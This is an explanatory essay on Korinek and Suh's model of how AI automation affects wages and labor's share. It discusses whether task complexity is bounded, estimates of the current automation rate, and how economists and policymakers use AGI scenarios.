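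A society could also choose to reserve a tail of tasks for humans. Korinek and Suh call jobs that stay human after machines can do them "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the basic model, reserving a fixed share of work is not enough to keep wages growing. If people kept 10 percent of tasks forever, the formulas imply that wages would rise to about 13.7, nearly ten times their starting level, and then stop. Output would stop growing too, because the reserved tasks would limit everything else.

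For wages to keep growing, the reserved share has to keep shrinking. According to Proposition 12, the best constant rate for it to shrink, as far as wages are concerned, is the lower of the two thresholds, 9 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, the policy changes nothing until year 14, when automation would otherwise become too fast. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces almost nothing compared with what it would under full automation.

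That growing gap would make the policy harder to sustain, since even a small part of the lost output could pay people far more than their wages. Reserved jobs may also erode for other reasons. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving verdicts to people. And if robots could imitate people well enough, customers might not know whether they were paying for a human.

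## Can the shape of the complexity distribution be known?

The shape of the complexity distribution cannot be learned from data early enough to help anyone plan. In Korinek and Suh's model, a task's complexity is the amount of computation a machine needs to do it, and nobody can observe that amount until a machine does the task. Data from automated tasks therefore cover only the lower part of the distribution, while long-run wages depend on the upper part.

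The following example does not come from the paper. Two economies start with the same set of human tasks. In one, complexity has a Pareto tail, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year. In the other, complexity is bounded, and machines can do every task after 100 years.

| Years | Tasks left with a Pareto tail | Tasks left with a bound | Yearly loss of remaining tasks with a bound |
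|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 37% | none | – |

After ten years the economies differ by half a percentage point, and after twenty by less than two. The last column makes them slightly easier to tell apart, because people in the bounded economy lose a growing fraction of their remaining tasks each year. But an infinite tail would produce the same acceleration if machines started to improve faster. An observer can infer only the rate of automation λg from the data, and this rate combines the thickness of the tail with the speed of the machines.

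Some bounds would be undetectable until automation reached them. If the distribution followed the Pareto curve exactly until 5 percent of tasks were left and then ended, the bounded and unbounded economies would look identical for 300 years. Full automation would prove that a bound exists, but remaining human work could never prove that there isn't one, because the bound could lie at a higher level of complexity.

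### The brain as an upper limit

The argument that task complexity is bounded rests on the brain's limited computing power. Korinek and Suh cite *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. At that rate, an hour of human thought would take a machine at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a career of 80,000 working hours about 3 × 10²³. No atomistic task lasts a whole career, so if Carlsmith's estimate is right, the second figure is an upper bound on the complexity of any atomistic task that humans perform.

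In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), Korinek extends the argument to emotion, creativity and intuition. On this view, these are outputs of neural circuits, however intricate, so their complexity has an upper limit, like that of everything else the brain does.

One gap in the argument is that the model counts the computation a machine needs, which can differ enormously from what the brain uses. Korinek and Suh note that a sum that takes a computer one operation probably takes a human brain the equivalent of billions. A machine with poor software can instead need more computation than the brain. Still, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain could do whatever the brain does, using a huge but finite amount of computation. The complexity of purely cognitive work therefore seems very likely to be bounded.

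The location of the hardest task is much less certain. The two AGI scenarios fix a date for full automation and set the hardest task's complexity at the level machines will have reached by then. If full automation is 20 years away and the automation index doubles every two years, the hardest task is about a thousand times as complex as what machines can handle now. If the index doubles every six months, the factor is about a trillion.

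In 2023, Korinek observed that by many measures the leading AI models were already close to the brain in computational complexity. If computation alone determined what machines could do, those models should have been able to do almost everything people can, but they could not. Either the brain's limit is higher than those measures suggest, or machines also need something besides computation.

### Does new work extend the tail?

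The case against a bound on task complexity comes from economic history. Since the Industrial Revolution, workers have moved from automated tasks to more complex ones, and Korinek presents the unbounded distribution as a straightforward extrapolation of that experience. The extrapolation is weaker than it looks, because workers could have moved this way for two centuries even if there were a bound, provided it was still far away.

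Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, considers which of the two distributions describes the real world. She at first favors the unbounded one because she likes the idea of "fractal complexity". She also repeats a point she credits to "Phil", evidently Philip Trammell, that work keeps subdividing. Many people now do narrow versions of what their ancestors would have called the work of a scribe or a philosopher, which those ancestors would have counted as less than 1 percent of all tasks.

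She hesitates over Korinek and Suh's reply that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks, as prompt engineering did. (She attributes the passage to a different paper.) The reply supports the assumption of a fixed set of tasks, but it also makes an infinite tail harder to believe. Korinek and Suh describe atomistic tasks as reflecting basic brain functions. A brain presumably has a finite number of these, so one of them must be the hardest. People can combine tasks into ever longer projects, but on this account that only adds tasks without making any of them harder.

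Someone who believes in the infinite tail could answer that holding a project together is itself a task. Korinek and Suh's example of teaching economics includes "keeping track of the plan", which may get harder without limit as plans grow. But one person can keep track of only so much. Larger plans need more people, each keeping track of a limited share, or notes and software that store part of the plan.

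Under the looser reading of complexity, some tasks stay human because society wants them to, so the brain's limits have no bearing on the tail of the distribution. But there is no reason to expect laws and customs to follow a Pareto curve, or to give way at a constant rate as computers improve.

Nottingham suggests a way to extend the tail deliberately, by using AI to make people more capable. In the model, this would raise the complexity of the hardest task humans can do. That maximum would have to grow about as fast as the automation index to hold off full automation indefinitely. Even at the pace of Moore's Law, it would have to double every two years, far faster than any form of education has achieved.

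Korinek has changed how he treats new work. In his 2023 article, business as usual meant that AI would create new, more productive jobs for the workers it displaced. The 2024 model excluded new tasks by definition. In the 2026 scenarios paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues make the number of new labor tasks per automated task a parameter that anyone building a scenario has to choose.

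### Is computation the right measure?

A task may be hard to automate for reasons other than the computation it requires. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that machines take over a task once someone can measure it, whether or not it is simple. They expect pay to fall quickly for highly complex work that is easy to measure, however much training it used to require.

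Their formula for the cost of automating a task is

cost = information entropy of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Entropy here means the number of subtle variables someone would have to measure to tell good work from bad. Knowledge includes public information and companies' private data. Firms automate a task once automating it costs less than the wage.

Under the rearranged formula, machines do every task whose entropy is below the product of the wage, computing power and knowledge. As in Korinek and Suh's model, a threshold moves along a distribution of tasks, but ranking tasks by entropy instead of complexity changes their order. Doubling the available knowledge raises the threshold as much as doubling computing power, so a job that few people have ever documented can remain with humans even if it takes very little computation. This would help explain why models with roughly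 brain-like computation could not do all human work in 2023.

Catalini and colleagues' account does not settle whether the tail of the complexity distribution ends. They expect people to keep the work of checking what machines produce, especially where the truth takes years to emerge, as with a venture capital investment. But they also describe the unmeasured part of work as a retreating frontier. Once someone turns a check into a test that software can run, such as a unit test for computer code, machines can do the checking.

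Measurability also limits what we can learn about the distribution from tests of AI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Most were software tasks, and their length was the time a skilled person would need. Human time is a poor proxy for machine computation, as walking and spreadsheets show. The tasks also had clear criteria for success, so they came from the measurable part of the distribution. METR's results are good evidence that the automation index is rising quickly, but they provide little evidence about how much work lies far beyond it.

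### How fast is automation now?

The speed of automation is easier to estimate than the shape of the tail. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, with general productivity constant and labor scarce, the wage equation implies

λg = (1 − σ) × growth of output per worker + σ × yearly percentage fall in the labor share

With σ at 0.5, output growth of 2 percent and a steady labor share, the formula gives the business-as-usual rate of 1 percent a year. Recent US data give a higher rate. Scheid (2026) reports that labor's share of output fell from 55.3 to 54.1 percent in a year, a drop of about 2.2 percent. If output per hour grew by 2 percent, the formula puts the rate of automation at about 2.1 percent. The choice of σ hardly matters here, because the result is a weighted average of 2 and 2.2 percent.

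A single year is weak evidence. By September, Fortune (2026) reported a labor share of 52.8 percent, the lowest since 1947, so the share had fallen about as much again in a few months. The formula also attributes the entire decline to automation, even though profit margins, which competition eliminates in the model, were at a record high. According to Fortune, the productivity gains behind these numbers came from a decade of older automation, cost cutting and capital spending, not from AI.

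Direct counts of automated tasks are no more precise. Catalini and colleagues cite an index in which AI's skills overlap with work worth 11.7 percent of US wages, while the skills for which researchers have observed AI adoption account for only 2.2 percent. An estimate of the automated share can vary fivefold depending on whether it counts the work machines could do or only the work they are doing. To tell the two economies in the table apart after ten years, the estimate would need an error of less than half a percentage point.

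Whether 2 percent a year is fast depends on the rate above which labor's share eventually vanishes. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, that rate is 9 percent, the lower of the two thresholds in Proposition 7.

That figure is not very reassuring, because it depends on how productive capital would be in an almost fully automated economy. If the yearly return A were 22 percent instead of 50, the threshold would be 2 percent, about the recent US rate. Raising σ from 0.5 to about 0.89, with A still at 50 percent, would also give a threshold of 2 percent.

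Researchers also disagree about where today's economy stands. Korinek and Suh's simulation starts just past the point where automation alone raises wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) also find that wages rise and then fall with automation, and that the labor share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. But they estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries have not yet reached that peak, so further automation would raise wages there even as labor's share fell. This is good news for the near term, but the estimate applies to the next tasks to be automated, not the last ones.

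### Do high wages speed up automation?

Nottingham credits "Phil" with the objection that high wages are a reason to automate whatever people still do, which bears on the model's fixed growth rate *g*. If the objection is right, high wages would undermine the business-as-usual scenario that produces them, and labor's share could fall even with unbounded complexity.

Catalini and colleagues' formula allows a rough estimate of the effect, because its threshold includes the wage. If the automation index rises in proportion to the wage, on top of its usual growth at the pace of Moore's Law, the rate of automation in the business-as-usual scenario goes from 1 percent a year to about 1.06 percent, and long-run wage growth from 2 to about 2.1 percent. The changes are small because the tail is so thick that slightly better incentives result in few additional tasks being automated.

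A thinner tail makes the objection more serious. If λ is 0.2, automation without the feedback runs at 7 percent a year and labor keeps a positive share of income. The feedback raises the rate to about 10 percent, above the 9 percent threshold, so labor's share goes to zero, though wages keep rising. The feedback weakens as wage growth slows and stops when wages stop rising, so it cannot make wages collapse by itself. The threshold for a collapse stays at 18 percent.

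High wages could also draw more money into AI research, which would raise *g* directly. Higher wages increase the reward for this research, but where it depends mainly on people they also increase its cost, so the incentive to invest may hardly change. The cost would not rise in this way if research ran mostly on computers, so the feedback would grow stronger as AI systems took over more of the research.

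### How economists use the scenarios

Without a way to measure the tail, Korinek recommends preparing for several possibilities. In 2023 he gave each of three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five years. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides evidently by Korinek, repeats the 10 percent minimum but puts the fastest case at three to five years, which would mean AGI between late 2027 and late 2029.

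These probabilities are very loose, since business as usual could have a chance of 11 percent or nearly 80 percent. Korinek says the simulated paths illustrate possibilities and are not precise predictions, and he suggests watching AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics to see which path events resemble. Others have used the numbers more literally. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) includes Korinek and Suh in a chart of projected US output up to 2035, alongside forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey.

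Policymakers have also taken up scenario planning. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* summarizes a scenario-planning exercise that the IMF held with a University of Virginia initiative in December 2025.

In the Anthropic Institute paper, Korinek and colleagues describe each scenario by how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks appear. They therefore no longer need a complexity distribution. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

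They also asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty, and asked about adoption and jobs. The median answers imply that output in 2030 will be about 8 percent higher than it would be without AI. The survey measures beliefs about the tail of the complexity distribution, and the respondents know no more about that tail than economists do.

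In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. If output would have grown by about 2 percent a year without AI, the scenario implies roughly 8 percent automation a year in Korinek and Suh's terms, far above the recent US rate. Four years at that rate would still not reveal whether complexity has a bound. It is not even clear yet which of the three scenarios will occur, because AI's effects on the labor market have so far been small. Korinek and colleagues write that this could mean the effects will stay modest, or that a much more extreme scenario has only just begun.
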